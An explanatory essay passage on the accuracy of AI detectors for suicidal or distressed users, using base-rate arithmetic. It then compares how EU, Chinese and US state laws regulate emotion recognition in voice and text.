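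Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users and 0.15% of them, OpenAI's figure for explicit suicidal signs, are in danger. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, both invented for illustration.

- Of the 1,500 users in danger, the detector flags 1,350 and misses 150.
- Of the 998,500 other users, it flags 1%, or 9,985.

The detector raises 11,335 flags in total, and 1,350 / 11,335, or about 12%, are right. Specificity has far more influence on that share than sensitivity does, because almost everyone belongs to the second group:

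| Sensitivity | Specificity | People in danger flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 100% | 99% | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

The last row shows what might happen if the operator raised the threshold on the detector in the second row. Nearly half the flags would be correct, but the service would miss 600 people in danger instead of 150.

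False alarms also make it hard to measure how common the danger is. The detector in the second row flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. An operator can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives the correct 0.15%. If the operator mistakenly believes the false-positive rate is 0.9%, it gives 0.26%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates, and this is one way that could happen. OpenAI's 0.15% is an estimate of how many users show signs, which may differ from how many are in danger.

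A second, more careful check can remove many of the false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the true flags and cleared 95% of the false ones, 1,215 true and about 499 false flags would remain, so 71% would be right. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but some texts, such as a convincing suicide note written for a novel, might fool both.

### What a flag can justify

With 9,985 false flags for 1,350 true ones, a response reaches about 7.4 people who don't need it for each person who does. By the previous section's rule for adapting replies, a response is worthwhile if it helps someone in danger more than 7.4 times as much as it harms someone who isn't. A kind sentence and a helpline number easily meet that standard, because they may matter a great deal to a person thinking about suicide and at worst mildly annoy the novelist.

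Sending the police to a user's home is riskier than the gentle response, because a mistaken visit can frighten a family, reveal private conversations or put someone at risk from a violent partner. Most people who write about suicide will not die that week, and a visit doesn't always prevent a death, which weakens the argument that one saved life outweighs many bad visits. The gentle response also provides some of the benefit already, so a visit should be judged by what it adds.

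Coercion can also make the detector's flags less reliable. If half of the people in danger stopped confiding in the chatbot because they feared a visit, the number of correct flags would fall to 675. Only 6% of flags would be correct, with no change to the software.

Between these responses, the assistant can ask the user whether she is thinking of ending her life. Suppose 80% of the flagged people in danger say yes, as do 2% of the others, perhaps because they misunderstand or feign distress. About 1,280 people would say yes, and 84% of them would be in danger. A yes is therefore a much better basis than the flag alone for urging someone to call an emergency service or offering to connect her to a trained person. The 270 people in danger who say no would still need the helpline number, so the assistant should continue the gentle response after a denial.

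### Passing emotions and depression

An emotion can pass in minutes and a crisis can develop within hours, whereas depression is a condition in which low mood or loss of interest, along with other symptoms, persists for at least two weeks. Even a correct "sad" label on a clip is therefore not a diagnosis. Someone who isn't depressed can sound miserable after missing a train, and people with depression can still laugh at a joke.

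Developers of voice-based depression screening software record people speaking and compare the software's output with a reference standard, the measure they treat as correct. The stronger standard is a structured interview by a clinician who doesn't know the software's result. A cheaper one is a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which asks how often nine symptoms have occurred in the past two weeks and scores each from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more commonly counts as a positive screen. Testing against the questionnaire measures how well the software predicts people's answers, including any that are mistaken or guarded.

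The share of a test's flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, meaning how common depression is among the people tested. A hypothetical voice test might have 70% sensitivity and 75% specificity. Among 1,000 people, 10% of whom are depressed, it would flag 70 correctly and 225 wrongly, so 24% of its flags would be correct. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 40% are depressed, it would flag 280 correctly and 150 wrongly, so 65% would be correct. A vendor's trial at such a clinic would therefore overstate how reliable the flags would be in a workforce where depression is less common.

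A patient can fill in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, in a few minutes, so voice screening is most useful when people are unlikely to answer a questionnaire. Those people may also object to software that analyses their voices without their permission.

### European law: voice, text and the workplace

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion inference mainly according to the kind of data a system uses. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data result from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which can include the voice.

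The definition covers emotions such as happiness, anger and shame. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, according to the preamble text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*. Software that only detects a raised voice is also excluded, unless it uses that to infer an emotion.

The EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble gives two grounds for the ban. *Recital 44* raises serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It lists the key shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The other ground is the imbalance of power, since an employee or student can't easily refuse.

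The doubts about reliability fit the evidence in earlier sections, such as the failure of listeners and classifiers to predict how excited students in the MuSE recordings said they felt. But those doubts apply equally to customers, whom the ban doesn't protect, so the power imbalance better explains why the ban covers employees and students. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives the Commission's examples: the ban covers a call centre that uses voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but not one that uses it to track customers' emotions. The Commission also considers recruitment and university admissions to be covered.

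According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and monitoring employees for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. A safety use has to protect life or health, so preventing fraud or theft isn't enough. The forum also points out that the Act doesn't distinguish moods from emotions, so the legal status of a workplace depression screen is unclear unless the screen qualifies as medical.

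Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover inferring emotion from written text. Text also falls outside the high-risk category for emotion recognition, because the definition covers only systems that use biometric data. An employer could therefore run staff emails through an emotion classifier without breaching the ban, although data protection and employment law would still apply. A transcript of a call probably counts as text, but software that also measures the caller's pauses and speaking rate would be harder to exempt.

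Data protection law had already restrained some of these uses. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. It found that the bank's analysis of customers and employees broke several principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The authority didn't need to classify the voices as biometric data to reach this finding.

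The workplace and education ban has been enforceable since 2 February 2025, according to CMS's account of the Act's timetable. Emotion recognition elsewhere, such as the analysis of customers' voices, is classed as high-risk and carries duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

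### China and the US states

China's rules address a different concern, that people may become emotionally dependent on companion apps. The Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuous emotional interaction to the public. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools if these don't involve such interaction.

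The Measures do require some detection. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), Article 13 tells providers to identify safety risks to users promptly while protecting their privacy. It then sets out two levels of response:

- If a provider discovers that a user has developed extreme emotions, the service must generate soothing content and encourage her to seek help.
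- If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces a major loss of property, the provider must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact.

Providers must collect those contact details in advance. They must also remind users who show signs of overdependence that they are talking to an AI, and their safety assessments must cover how they identify extreme situations. The official news agency Xinhua (2026) summarises the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

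The Measures don't set an accuracy standard or define "extreme emotions", a phrase translators have read differently. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, refers to extreme mood swings, which a provider could detect only by comparing a user's messages over time. It also refers to life-threatening states that are clearly shown, which may not require the user to state an intention.

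The two levels roughly correspond to gentle and coercive responses. A provider can offer soothing words after a weak flag, but it needs clear signs before calling a relative. If it called relatives after every flag from the illustrative detector, 88% of the calls would be mistaken. The draft would also have required a human to take over in extreme situations, but Geopolitechs reports that the final version dropped this requirement.

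The fines are modest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the largest at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is probably the greater threat to a large company.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares the Chinese draft with companion chatbot laws in New York and California, and concludes that the American approach leaves the relationship up to the user and intervenes only against extremes such as suicide and self-harm. New York requires companion services to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. California requires a referral when a user expresses such thoughts, so services must be able to recognise them. Neither duty includes detecting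 whether a user is merely sad, angry or lonely.

Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that other states have passed laws on disclosure and user safety. The duties these laws impose vary, so a service that complies in New York may have to do more elsewhere.

### Where the rules pull apart

A detector that helps a company comply with the law in one place can be illegal in another. Suppose a company sells the public in China a voice companion trained to recognise extreme emotions from tone, partly to satisfy Article 13. If a European employer offered the same product to its staff, it would infer their emotions from biometric data, which the AI Act bans unless the medical or safety exception applies.

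| Use | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| An employer infers staff stress from their voices | Banned | Outside the companion rules |
| A call centre infers customers' anger from their voices | Allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Outside the companion rules |
| A public companion app looks for suicidal statements in text | Outside the emotion recognition rules | Part of the duty to identify safety risks |
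| A public companion app infers extreme emotion from voices | Allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | One way to meet the duty, though the rules don't specify voice |

A single conversation is unlikely to fall under both sets of rules. Latham & Watkins think the Chinese Measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad, and services for internal use are probably exempt too. The conflict therefore mainly affects companies that want one design for every market. They could avoid most of it by detecting danger from words alone, which the European ban permits and which can also be used to meet the Chinese and New York duties. However, the service would then miss a user who says "I'm fine" but sounds distressed.

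A student helpline at a European university that analysed voices for suicidal intent might qualify for the ban's safety exception, because it protects life. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers intentions. But the university could not use the same software to monitor students' general stress, or reuse the helpline data for any other purpose.

China's rules require a provider to contact someone close to a user in danger (Article 13), but generally forbid it from sharing the user's interaction data with third parties without her express consent (Article 16). A provider can reduce this conflict by telling the contact that the user may need help without passing on what she wrote, though even that reveals something she may have told only the chatbot.
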